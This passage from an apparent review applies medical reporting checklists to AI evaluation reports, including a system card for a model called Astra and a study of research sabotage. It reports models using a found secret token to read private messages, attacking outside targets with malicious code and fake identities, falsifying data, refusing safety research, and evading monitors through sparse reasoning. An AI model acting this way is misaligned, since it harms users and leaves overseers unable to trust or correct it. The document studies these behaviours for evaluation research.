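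*Reporting guidance for violence risk assessment predictive validity studies*, which introduced the RAGEE checklist, claimed only that the checklist had the potential to improve the literature. The experts on its panel were highly satisfied with it, but their satisfaction doesn't show that researchers follow it. Some areas also have few studies to audit. For tools that predict violence by adolescents against their families, reviewers who wanted to apply RAGEE found only seven validation studies, so each study would change an item's compliance rate by about 14 percentage points.

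Compliance can also be poor because a requirement is impossible to meet. In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity as an integrated judgement of whether evidence supports both the inferences and the actions based on test scores. Cizek, who wants to separate the meaning of scores from their use, claims that nobody has ever produced such a judgement and that nobody could. If he is right, an audit that required one would find no compliance, however hard test developers tried.

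### Prediction models in medicine

Heus and colleagues measured how complete reports were just before TRIPOD came out, to provide a baseline. They searched the ten journals with the highest impact factors in each of 37 clinical fields and found 146 eligible papers. Three of the researchers extracted the data and discussed doubtful cases with their co-authors. They counted a TRIPOD item as reported only if the paper gave every detail the item required. The median paper reported 44 per cent of the items that applied to it, with a range of 16 to 81 per cent.

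Some of the lowest figures reflect this strict scoring. Only 8 of the 170 models had a title with all four required details, and only 3 had an abstract with all 12. Readers can usually find these details elsewhere in the paper. Only 17 per cent of the models came with a complete formula, which is more serious because nobody can calculate a new patient's risk without one. Many models were published with the weight of each predictor but without the starting value to which the weights are added.

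Lenient scoring rules can raise the reported compliance rate. Heus and colleagues found that 28 per cent of the models, or about 48, met the item on blinding the people who assessed the outcome. But they counted the item as met when blinding was irrelevant, for example because the outcome was death from any cause, as it was for 23 models. If all 23 passed for this reason, only about 25 of the other 147 (17 per cent) met the item.

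Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022), in *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, audited 152 papers from 2018 and 2019. Two researchers coded each paper independently and then resolved disagreements. The median paper met 38.7 per cent of the applicable items on the TRIPOD reporting checklist. The checklist had been available for at least three years, but only 5 papers reported following it. Eighteen per cent justified the study size, and 24 per cent gave the numbers of participants and outcome events.

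More recently, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reviewed 75 studies of AI models for patients with sepsis in intensive care. In all three audits, papers reported discrimination much more often than calibration.

| Audit | Models studied | Reported discrimination | Reported calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heus and colleagues | 170 models from papers published before TRIPOD | 79% | 29% |
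| Andaur Navarro and colleagues | Machine-learning models in 152 papers, 2018–2019 | 70% | 13% |
| *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* | AI models for sepsis in 75 studies | 85% | 51% |

The higher calibration figure for sepsis might reflect better practice in recent years, a difference between clinical fields, or more generous coding. In that review, only 3 of the 75 studies evaluated a model prospectively, on patients whose outcomes had not yet occurred. The others could compare predictions with outcomes in existing records, but researchers who already have the outcomes can more easily adjust their analysis to fit them.

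Another audit shows that low compliance has persisted. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* covered 140 papers published in three leading radiology journals between December 2022 and May 2023. Their median adherence score was 57 per cent. Six papers cited TRIPOD and one included a completed checklist.

*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* scored 53 studies. The average score was 38 per cent for the 31 studies that used older statistical methods and 28 per cent for the 22 that used machine learning. But the reviewers scored the first group against TRIPOD and the second against TRIPOD+AI, which requires more, so the ten-point gap may be due as much to the checklists as to the quality of reporting. Scoring all 53 studies on the items that the two checklists share would give a fairer comparison.

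### Whether publishing a checklist changes reports

Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020), in *TRIPOD statement*, compared 32 papers from 2012–2014 with 38 from 2016–2017, before and after TRIPOD's publication in January 2015. All the papers came from seven leading general medical journals. The average paper reported 74 per cent of applicable items before TRIPOD and 76 per cent afterwards. The 95 per cent interval for the change ran from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 7. Reporting improved on 16 items, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 17.

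Papers were no more complete if they cited TRIPOD, or if they appeared in a journal that had published it or required authors to follow it. The five papers that included a completed checklist reported an average of 80 per cent of the items, even though their authors had gone through the list one by one. Five is a small sample, and authors who fill in a checklist may be unusually careful and would have written a complete paper anyway.

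The research itself seemed to improve more than the reporting. The share of papers that measured calibration rose from 66 to 87 per cent, but there were so few papers that the interval for the rise is about 2 to 41 points. Papers also handled missing data better. TRIPOD's explanatory document may have helped, since it discusses methods as well as reporting. But Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues point out that other guidelines and several series of articles on prediction research were published around the same time.

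A before-and-after study can't separate these influences, because nobody knows what would have happened without the checklist. If reporting was already improving by two points a year, a rise of six points over three years wouldn't be evidence that the checklist helped. The mix of papers can also change. In this study, diagnostic models fell from 41 to 11 per cent of the sample.

A change of this kind can hide a real improvement. Suppose that before a checklist comes out, simple studies score 80 per cent and complex ones 60 per cent, and that 80 per cent of papers describe simple studies. The average is 76 per cent. After publication, both types improve by four points, but half of the papers now describe complex studies:

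*average after publication = 0.5 × 84 + 0.5 × 64 = 74 per cent*

The overall score has fallen by two points even though both types of report improved.

Two years may also be too soon to see a checklist's effect. Many papers published in the first year after a checklist comes out report studies that researchers designed, and sometimes wrote up, before they could have read it. The same problem affects the first evidence on TRIPOD+AI. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Shashwat Singh, 2025) compared 214 abstracts on AI in orthopaedics from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI was published with 308 from the 18 months after. One rater scored each abstract on four items, and no second person checked the scores.

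None of the four changed significantly. The share of abstracts that gave the numbers of both participants and outcome events rose from 33 to 40 per cent (95 per cent interval for the change about −1 to 16 points), so there may have been a useful improvement. The share that gave confidence intervals fell slightly, from 19 to 17 per cent (about −9 to 5 points), so a large improvement is unlikely, at least in abstracts. Only 4 of the 522 abstracts gave a study registration.

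*The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor* found a small rise in median compliance, from 43.9 per cent for papers from 2011–2015 to 46.7 per cent for those from 2016–2020. It describes this as no improvement, yet reports a P value below 0.001, which would normally mean that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Results for other checklists vary. In their review of earlier work, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues reported that reporting improved modestly after the introduction of CONSORT, for randomised trials, and STARD, for studies of diagnostic accuracy. They found no clear improvement after STROBE, for observational studies, or REMARK, for studies of tumour markers. Journals that endorsed CONSORT or STARD published more complete reports than those that didn't, but they may have had stricter editors to begin with.

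Shashwat Singh argues that journals get better compliance when they require authors to submit a completed checklist. This is plausible, but one of the studies he cites is a before-and-after study of a single surgical journal, so it can't show what the requirement would achieve elsewhere.

An experiment would provide stronger evidence. Editors could choose at random which authors must submit a checklist, then have coders who don't know which authors were chosen score the published papers. A machine-learning conference that receives hundreds of benchmark papers could do this within a year. If random assignment is impractical, journals could introduce the requirement at different times, and researchers could track the trend in each journal's scores before and after the change.

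### AI benchmarks

The largest audit of AI benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), covers validity in general rather than compliance with one checklist. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model kept 522 of them. A team of 29 experts read those 522 and accepted 445. The experts couldn't recover papers the model had wrongly rejected, so some eligible benchmarks may be missing.

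One expert coded each paper, and a second expert independently coded a random sample of 46. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was a kappa of 0.52 averaged over 30 questions. This version of kappa assumes that random guesses would be spread evenly across the possible answers, so for a question with two answers, 0.52 corresponds to agreement on 76 per cent of papers. Given this level of disagreement, differences of a few points between these results shouldn't carry much weight.

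About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but in 48 per cent of those cases the concept had no widely agreed definition. So only about 41 per cent of all the papers gave a definition that most specialists would accept. Alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, often had contested targets such as "harmlessness". They made up 8 per cent of the sample (about 36 papers) and are probably the closest to cooperation tests. A contested definition is still useful if it is precise, because readers who reject it still know what the score measures.

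The audit recorded how authors chose their tasks, which shows only indirectly whether they justified the choice. About 39 per cent relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or using whatever material was at hand, and 12 per cent relied on it entirely. Random sampling from a defined set of tasks was used at least partly in 17 per cent and exclusively in 7 per cent. More than half used targeted sampling, in which authors define the range of possible tasks and deliberately select from it. This can be a good choice when, for example, the team with the 100 games wants equal numbers of late deliveries and better offers from rivals, even if late deliveries are far more common at work.

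Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest can't easily tell whether chance explains a gap between two models.

Bean and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the papers presented some evidence that the benchmark measured what was claimed. Their count was generous, because the evidence could include the use of realistic coding problems, which bears only on a test's content. About 35 per cent of the papers compared the benchmark with others on similar subjects, and 31 per cent compared it with a more realistic setting.

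The last figure is the audit's closest measure of how many papers related benchmark scores to an outside criterion. It is probably an overestimate, because a more realistic setting may still be a simulation. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Outsiders can sometimes supply part of the missing evidence by comparing published scores across benchmarks, but they can't relate those scores to a criterion that nobody has recorded.

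The sample of 445 papers also has limits as evidence about AI evaluation reports. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, before most of the cooperation tests discussed here, and all passed peer review at a selective conference, which a system card doesn't have to do. BetterBench (2024), an earlier project by Reuel and colleagues, was broader, with recommendations for the whole life of a benchmark, but benchmarks are only one of the three kinds of AI evaluation report. Poor statistics in conference papers therefore don't show whether system cards are better or worse.

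### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Three of the figures in these audits are similar, but they measure different things and don't show that the three fields are equally careful. Sixteen per cent of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, 17 per cent of recent orthopaedic abstracts gave confidence intervals, and 14 per cent of the older clinical models fully met TRIPOD's item on performance. The benchmark figure covers whole papers and accepts any statistical comparison. The orthopaedic figure covers only abstracts, which have little space, and many of those papers may give intervals in the main text. The TRIPOD item required discrimination, calibration and confidence intervals, so a paper could fail it despite giving an interval for its AUC.

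Scoring rules can produce even larger differences. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 studies related to cancer, found that every title and abstract met TRIPOD+AI. *Risk prediction models for cardiac rupture after acute myocardial infarction* gave every paper full marks for title and abstract under the original TRIPOD, whereas Heus and colleagues had found that only 5 per cent of titles and 2 per cent of abstracts complied. The reviewers probably gave credit for a reasonable title without checking each detail, since titles in these two areas are unlikely to comply twenty times as often.

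Reviews that use the same scoring method can still produce very different figures. For the years before TRIPOD, Heus and colleagues found that papers reported a median of 44 per cent of TRIPOD items, while Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues found an average of 74 per cent for much the same period. Both used the scoring method that the TRIPOD group later published, but Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues looked only at seven prestigious journals and also counted information in supplements. Heus and colleagues found no relation between a journal's impact factor and how complete its reports were, so prestige alone may not explain the gap. However, their journals had a median impact factor of 5.3, so this finding may not apply to the most prestigious ones.

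*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, has the same difficulty and does not combine two audits it discusses, because they differed in checklist, unit, period and sample. In Shashwat Singh's audit, no abstract met all four items. The other audit scored 24 full papers on shoulder replacement, which met an average of 11.6 of TRIPOD's 22 items, or 53 per cent.

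Coders also make errors, and using language models to do the coding could add more. He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, had language models judge whether reports of randomised trials followed the CONSORT guideline. The best two reached a kappa of only 0.28 with expert judgements. Newer models may do better, but anyone who uses one to audit hundreds of system cards should first check a sample of its answers against human coding.

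Bean and colleagues also partly measured how studies were done, while the TRIPOD audits mainly measured what papers reported. Suppose a team writes, "We used these 100 games because they were free to download." Under a reporting checklist, the team would get credit for saying how it chose its tasks, but Bean and colleagues would record convenience sampling, which they consider the weakest method.

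Large gaps between figures are safer to interpret when the figures come from the same audit, because the same coders read the same papers. Andaur Navarro and colleagues found that 70 per cent of papers reported discrimination and 13 per cent reported calibration. Stricter or looser coding might change both figures, but it is unlikely to reverse their order.

### Gaps that AI shares and gaps of its own

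Reports in both medicine and AI often lack uncertainty estimates and registered plans. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* reviewed nine studies that used language models to read breast cancer pathology reports. Only two of the studies had registered protocols, and four made their code available. Medical researchers have had registers and checklists for years, so having such tools evidently isn't enough to make people use them.

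AI benchmarks lack a criterion much more often than studies in psychology or medicine do. A study of violence risk or sepsis has an outcome because its purpose is to compare scores with that outcome, even if it defines the outcome poorly or fails to blind the people who judge it. A benchmark paper can meet its field's standards without including any later behaviour for the scores to predict.

The comparison is slightly unfair to AI because the medical audits covered only papers about prediction, while Bean and colleagues included benchmarks of every kind. An audit limited to AI papers that make a predictive claim would be a closer match. Contested definitions are also less specific to AI than they appear from the medical figures. A medical outcome such as death is easy to define, but psychologists have argued for decades about what intelligence and personality mean.

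Reusing test items causes a problem that is milder in human testing. About 43 per cent of the benchmarks took at least some tasks from earlier benchmarks, and 31 per cent used tasks written by a language model. A model may have seen reused items in training, and the items may also carry hidden restrictions. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those questions wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers. Similarly, a team that copies its Prisoner's Dilemma from a textbook, with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, learns only how agents respond to that familiar set of payoffs, although a supplier's offer could make breaking an agreement worth fifty times as much as keeping it.

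## Sixteen requirements applied to AI evaluation reports

An audit of hundreds of papers can count omissions, but a close reading of a few shows more clearly how an omission affects what readers can conclude. This section scores three reports. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes the Concordia contest, a test of cooperation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an alignment section on whether the company's new model respects restrictions and is honest with users. In an outside evaluation, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research.

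Three reports can illustrate how the requirements work, but they can't show how common any omission is. Another three might well get different verdicts.

The verdicts cover the whole Concordia report and the text of the system card's main alignment section, but not that section's charts or appendices. For the paper by Souly and colleagues, they cover the summary, the methods and the check of how realistic the simulation was. That paper's column uses "not found" instead of "omitted" because the paper's later sections may contain the information.

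### What each report concludes

Six of the sixteen requirements concern a criterion and apply only if a report draws a conclusion about behaviour outside the test. The verdicts on those six therefore depend on what the report's authors claim.

The Concordia contest paper concludes that the contest revealed "significant gaps between current agent capabilities and the robust generalization required for reliable cooperation". This claim is about how well agents handle unfamiliar situations, which the contest tested with 14 scenarios that contestants hadn't seen. The paper doesn't predict how any agent will behave at work. A company that chose its purchasing agent from the contest's rankings would be interpreting them in a new way, and would have to justify that interpretation under Standard 1.4.

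Other cooperation tests also make limited claims. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) examines three models in three social dilemmas, in populations of up to hundreds of agents. It presents its results as signs of risk and of differences between models, and disclaims "precise predictions of deployment outcomes", so readers can't fault it for not providing predicted rates. However, it also recommends two of its analyses as "inexpensive pre-deployment checks". Such checks are useful only if their results are related to what happens after deployment, so the recommendation needs some evidence of that relationship.

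*CoopEval* offers developers "a signal on cooperation-oriented reasoning capabilities in mixed-motive games", which is a claim about games. Part of the benchmark couldn't help a company choose between agents anyway, because without an added mechanism to encourage cooperation, every model defected throughout and got the same score.

OpenAI claims more in its system card, which states that Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecast in the alignment section estimates that Astra would take 53 per cent fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol in coding work by OpenAI's staff. OpenAI calls this "an additional signal about internal deployment risk" and cautions that it doesn't directly measure safety outside the company. But in its discussion of monitoring, the company says that its alignment evaluations overall "make us confident in still deploying this model to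 the wider public". The forecast is only part of the evidence for this conclusion about deployment.

Souly and colleagues are more cautious. They found no sabotage and call this "initial evidence against" a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 having tendencies that would add to the risk. They warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught, or only after some other trigger. Still, a tendency to sabotage research matters because of what the model would do in a real laboratory, so the requirements about a criterion mostly apply here too.

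### Whether the checklists apply at all

AI developers could object that RAGEE is for studies of violence risk and TRIPOD+AI is for clinical prediction models. None of the three AI reports describes a study that followed agents into real use, so marking them down for a missing follow-up might seem as unfair as criticising a blood pressure survey for not counting heart attacks.

The objection is right that neither checklist binds these authors, and a survey of blood pressure doesn't need to count heart attacks. But if its authors predicted that one town would have fewer heart attacks than another, they would need to support the prediction with evidence that the survey alone didn't require.

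The Standards likewise make test developers responsible for supporting their own recommendations (comment on Standard 1.2). According to the same comment, no type of evidence is inherently better than the others, because the value of evidence depends on its quality and its relevance to the intended interpretation. Standard 1.5 covers implied promises as well as explicit ones, and a developer that cites its evaluations as grounds for releasing a model implies that the release will be acceptably safe.

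This gives AI developers some freedom. OpenAI doesn't have to finish a follow-up study before saying anything about deployment, and a simulation could be good evidence if similar simulations have predicted real behaviour. RAGEE and TRIPOD+AI then help readers work out what they need to know about that evidence. Developers can also avoid much of the burden by claiming less, as the Concordia organisers do.

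The Standards have no authority over AI companies either. The argument for applying them is that a prediction about an AI agent can go wrong in many of the same ways as a prediction about a person, so readers need much of the same information to judge it.

### The verdicts

| Requirement | Concordia report | OpenAI on Astra | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Partly met: defines cooperative intelligence but names no decision | Met: anticipates changes in misbehaviour during internal coding work | Met: assesses whether AI research assistants sabotage safety research |
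| Warnings against other uses | Partly met: lists limitations, but none about choosing agents for work | Met: says the forecast doesn't directly measure external safety | Met: says the tests cover few scenarios and one route to harm |
| Instrument version and modifications | Partly met: names the software version and model, but only participants' complaints mention a mid-contest change | Partly met: has a dated change log but doesn't name the model that simulated tools | Met: describes changes to the testing software and its instructions |
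| Sample description | Met: lists 25 entries and a baseline agent | Partly met: describes 54,218 coding tasks, but gives no number of runs for OpenAI's other tests | Partly met: names four models; number of runs not found |
| Sample-size justification | Omitted | Omitted | Not found |
| Differences from deployment | Partly met: mentions the text-only format and narrow range of scenarios | Met: covers missing safeguards, realism and evaluation awareness | Met: covers realism and evaluation awareness |
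| Score consistency | Partly met: standard errors and five ranking methods, but no intervals for the main ratings | Omitted | Partly met: separates three ways of counting, but no estimate of variation between runs found |
| Rater agreement | Omitted: no check of the language models that assigned scores and ratings | Omitted: no error rates for the monitor | Partly met: people reviewed some of the flagged cases |
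| Criterion and time horizon | Not applicable | Partly met: defines serious misbehaviour but no period | Partly met: describes sabotage but no period |
| Source of criterion data | Not applicable | Omitted: no outcomes from real use of Astra | Not found |
| Length of follow-up | Not applicable | Omitted | Not found |
| Discrimination with an interval | Not applicable | Omitted: compares two models without an interval | Not applicable: no confirmed sabotage |
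| Counts by score band | Not applicable | Partly met: counts of serious flags for each model | Not found |
| Calibration | Not applicable | Omitted: no observed rates to compare with the forecast | Not applicable: no predicted rate |
| Authorship of the test | Met | Met | Met |
| Protocol or registration | Partly met: fixed the scenario labels in advance | Omitted | Not found |

Column totals would be misleading because the requirements differ so much in importance and difficulty. Naming a test's authors takes one line, while tracking agents in deployment can take months.

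All three reports make clear who wrote the tests. Readers can also identify other interests from the Concordia report. Google DeepMind co-sponsored the contest, employs several of the authors and hosts the Concordia software, and every contestant's agent ran on Gemma 2, a Google model. The organisers say they chose Gemma 2 for its performance per unit of cost after also evaluating Llama and Mistral models. Many contestants are also named as authors.

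The organisers call their scenario labels "pre-registered", meaning that before the contest began, they recorded which skills each scenario would require. This stopped them from fitting the labels to the results, but it is weaker than a public registration because they don't cite a dated entry that an outsider could check.

Souly and colleagues show why changes to an instrument are worth reporting. They used Petri, a program in which one language model invents a situation and tests another. In early trials, the testing model had instructions to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks sound suspicious. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve homework instead of helping students to learn, and the tested models sometimes refused. The researchers removed that instruction for some sets of scenarios and say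 which ones. Without this detail, readers might have blamed the tested models for refusals that the test had provoked.

### A forecast without an outcome

For its main forecast, OpenAI replayed its staff's past coding tasks, much as it had replayed ChatGPT conversations in its earlier study. Astra and Sol each wrote the last turn of every conversation, and another model simulated the tools' replies. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

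This is a useful definition of a criterion, and the examples help readers see what it covers. But the alignment section's text doesn't give the period the forecast covers or how often Astra did such things in real work.

A system card published on release day can't include a follow-up of the release. But OpenAI's staff had already used Astra under monitoring, and the company updated the card three times later in September. It could have compared the simulated rate with the rate in real internal work, or at least promised to do so. A testable version of the forecast might read:

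> We expect the monitor to flag about 63 serious actions by Astra per 100,000 coding tasks during its first 30 days of general use by our staff. We will publish the observed count, the number of tasks and the result of a human review.

The figure of 63 comes from OpenAI's simulation, in which the monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 tasks. Registering such a forecast would let readers check its calibration later.

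OpenAI has a good reason to run a simulation as well as monitor real use. People may give a new model harder tasks or more access, so its rate of misbehaviour could rise even if the model itself behaves better. Giving the old and new models the same tasks in a simulation makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that either model's rate would match its rate in real use.

Some indirect evidence suggests that it might. In the ChatGPT study, some simulated rates were close to the real ones, although one was wrong by a factor of about 20. For Astra, OpenAI reports that models reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored almost equally often in the simulation and in real traffic. This supports the view that the simulation is realistic, but seriously misaligned actions are much rarer than such reasoning and may depend on details that the simulation gets wrong.

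Souly and colleagues had less opportunity for a follow-up, because an outside institute can't normally watch a model work inside an AI company. They used records of ordinary coding to check the simulation's realism, but one can't tell from those records whether a model would sabotage safety research.

### Monitors that may miss more with one model

The comparison between Astra and Sol assumes that the monitor detects misalignment about equally well in both models. OpenAI writes that it judged misalignment in coding traffic from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But the same system card reports that Astra's chain of thought gives poorer evidence about misbehaviour than Sol's, mostly because it is shorter and sometimes almost empty.

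Suppose the monitor catches 80 per cent of Sol's serious actions but only 37 per cent of Astra's. The 73 flags for Sol and the 34 for Astra would then each correspond to just over 90 serious actions, and the whole apparent improvement would be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's.

The difference in detection would have to be that large to explain the entire result, and some evidence suggests it isn't. In OpenAI's monitoring tests, monitors that saw only a model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Many serious actions, such as deleting data, are visible without access to the model's reasoning. But monitors that saw both reasoning and actions did worse with Astra for most output lengths. Readers need the monitor's error rates for each model on the kinds of action it counts, and the alignment section's text doesn't give them.

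*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, goes further. Its author considers several of OpenAI's claims about the model's alignment unjustified and suspects that some apparently better behaviour is a warning sign. The lower number of flags is consistent with either this suspicion or a real improvement in behaviour. OpenAI does tell readers to weigh its results alongside the limitations of monitoring.

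Souly and colleagues face a related difficulty. A language model grader flagged possible sabotage, and people reviewed a subset of the flagged cases and judged them all false alarms. That review does not show how much real sabotage the grader missed. The researchers acknowledge that they could hardly tune the grader without confirmed cases. One solution would be to instruct a model to sabotage some tasks secretly, mix those transcripts with the others, and count how many the grader catches. This would give readers an estimate of the grader's sensitivity, though the grader might still miss subtler sabotage.

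Reviewing only a subset of the flagged cases also leaves some uncertainty about how many are real. If the reviewers had read 30 of them and found no sabotage, the upper limit of the 95 per cent interval for the share that are real would still be about 12 per cent.

A grader may also share the tested model's blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's evaluation of a later Claude model, where most of the evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the scenarios for every model, including itself. They chose it because it had performed best in early trials, and they named it, so readers can at least take this into account.

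The Concordia contest depended on language models even more heavily. One model scored agents based on each scenario's outcomes, and another rated their fairness, empathy and other traits from 1 to 5. The organisers report that agents with higher trait ratings tended to score better. Because both measures came from language models, their agreement could partly reflect a shared bias towards a particular negotiating style.

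### Zeros and ratios without counts

OpenAI gives enough information about its forecast for readers to calculate the uncertainty. If the flags are independent, the ratio of 34 to 73 has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.31 to 0.70. Astra's reduction in serious flags is therefore 53 per cent, with an interval of 30 to 69 per cent. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but "roughly half" sounds more precise than the data allow. The interval would probably be wider if many of the tasks came from the same few projects.

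Minor misbehaviour fell less sharply, by about 30 per cent. The monitor flagged 13.6 per cent of Astra's tasks at levels 1 or 2, compared with 19.5 per cent of Sol's. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, and OpenAI deserves credit for reporting a result that goes against its main conclusion. A company that gives its agent access to payment systems might care more about credential searches than about the overall rate.

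Several other results are harder to judge. In one test, OpenAI gave each model a very difficult hacking problem and hid in the surrounding system an easier, unauthorised way to get the answer. Sol attacked the unauthorised target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none, but the text doesn't give the number of runs. Astra solved the assigned problem 1.3 per cent of the time, which implies at least 75 runs. With 75 runs, the 95 per cent interval for its attack rate would be 0 to about 5 per cent. With 1,000, the upper limit would be about 0.4 per cent.

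That difference would matter to a company that runs thousands of agents. If 10,000 agents met a similar opportunity, an attack rate of 5 per cent would mean 500 attacks, and 0.4 per cent would mean 40. OpenAI warns that a zero in this test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary, but readers still need the count to see how far chance could explain the zero.

Ratios can leave out even more. The text says that Sol made misrepresentations in coding four times as often as Astra, and failed to admit that a search tool was broken ten times as often. A tenfold difference could mean 50 per cent against 5 per cent, or 1 per cent against 0.1 per cent, in which case both models would nearly always admit the problem.

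OpenAI reports 95 per cent confidence intervals elsewhere in the same system card, in its table on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). So unfamiliarity with the method can't explain why the alignment section's text omits them.

In Souly and colleagues' evaluation, the number of opportunities for sabotage matters as much as the number of runs, because a model that refuses a task has little chance to sabotage it. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. If a model refused throughout 40 of 100 scenarios, a finding of no sabotage would apply only to the other 60, and the upper limit of the 95 per cent interval for the sabotage rate would rise from about 3.6 to 6 per cent. Similarly, in a study of violence in the community, participants have no opportunity to commit it while they are in prison.

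### Conditions that change the answer

Astra's zero in OpenAI's hacking test contrasts with another result in the same section. The UK AI Security Institute put the model in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). It wrote malicious code for software that other people use and created fake identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

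The rate therefore depended heavily on the instructions. It also differed between two tests that both involved very difficult hacking problems and an unauthorised way forward. A company would have good reason to trust Astra with security work if it read only about OpenAI's test, and good reason not to if it read only about the institute's. Because OpenAI published both results, readers can see that neither gives a general rate at which Astra respects boundaries.

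In the institute's test, other models wrote all the tool replies, and Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nobody could be harmed, the 12 per cent would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real work. The institute said it didn't yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions and was running further experiments.

OpenAI's own forecast has the same problem to a lesser extent. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. To check whether this could explain the result, OpenAI dropped every task in which either model mentioned being tested, and Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. The check is sensible, but it can't remove tasks in which a model recognised the simulation without saying so. A judge model comparing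 real and simulated records mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, where perfect realism would give 50 per cent.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more reluctant to draw a conclusion. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. A reader who saw only these counts would probably have drawn a much stronger conclusion than Apollo, which said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at a higher one.

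A deployed agent's instructions can also change how two models compare. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications, where ambiguous requests could lead them to leak data or make unauthorised purchases. Without special instructions, Sol caused a bad outcome 18.8 per cent of the time and Astra 3.4 per cent, a ratio of 5.5. OpenAI then added a policy on when the model should ask for approval, which users get by default. The rates fell to 8.0 and 3.0 per cent, a ratio of 2.7. The second comparison is the better guide for ordinary users, and the report is more useful for including both.

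### Rankings that changed between rounds

The Concordia contest provides a small check on prediction, though its organisers don't claim to predict behaviour at work. They ranked all the entries in an opening round, then had the best five play against one another and a baseline agent. The entry MegaMind came first in the opening round, with an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 1588, but came last in the final, below the baseline. The winner of the final had placed fourth in the opening round, with 1564.

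The reversal is less surprising than it looks, because the five finalists were all within 26 points of one another. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of 24 points means the higher-rated agent should win about 53 per cent of the time. The contest had already removed most of the differences that could have made a prediction accurate, and opponents also changed between the rounds. MegaMind's last place depended on how the organisers combined the results, since the other ranking methods put it fourth in the final, ahead of the baseline.

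The organisers write that the top three agents were the strongest under every ranking method, but this is true only of the final. In the opening round, the agent placed third by Elo came sixth by another method, and the eventual winner's place ranged from joint second to thirteenth. Readers can find this because the organisers published all the rankings, but an interval around each Elo rating would have shown the uncertainty without a search through several tables.

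The average score looks much more certain, at 0.426 out of 1 with a standard error of 0.005. But agents' averages were fairly low in most scenarios and close to 90 per cent of the maximum in one. If the 14 scenario averages had a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error for a wider set of similar scenarios would be 0.20 ÷ √14, or about 0.05, which is ten times the published figure. The organisers warn that their scenarios cover "only a slice" of the situations agents may meet, and this calculation suggests how much uncertainty that could add.

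They also tried to use the skills each scenario required, the setting and the agent's role to predict agents' scores on held-out contest data. The predictions generally beat a simple guess, but for some agents every method did worse than assuming the agent would match its earlier average. Predicting how those agents would treat a real supplier would presumably be harder.

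## Reporting standards written for AI evaluations

Since 2025, researchers and public bodies have written rules specifically for AI evaluations, so evaluators no longer have to adapt a checklist written for studies of patients. The new rules go into far more detail than the older documents about how evaluators ran a model, but contain much less about whether anyone compared the scores with later behaviour. Several cover only tests of what a model can do, which excludes tests of how it tends to act, such as a cooperation test.

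### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for how developers' model reports should present tests of chemical and biological capabilities, such as whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work that would help someone make a weapon. They started from one co-author's checklist. Three co-authors extended it separately and merged their versions, and 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies then commented. Unlike the RAGEE panel, these experts didn't vote on each item. Five people tried out a late draft on two model reports, which helped to identify unclear wording.

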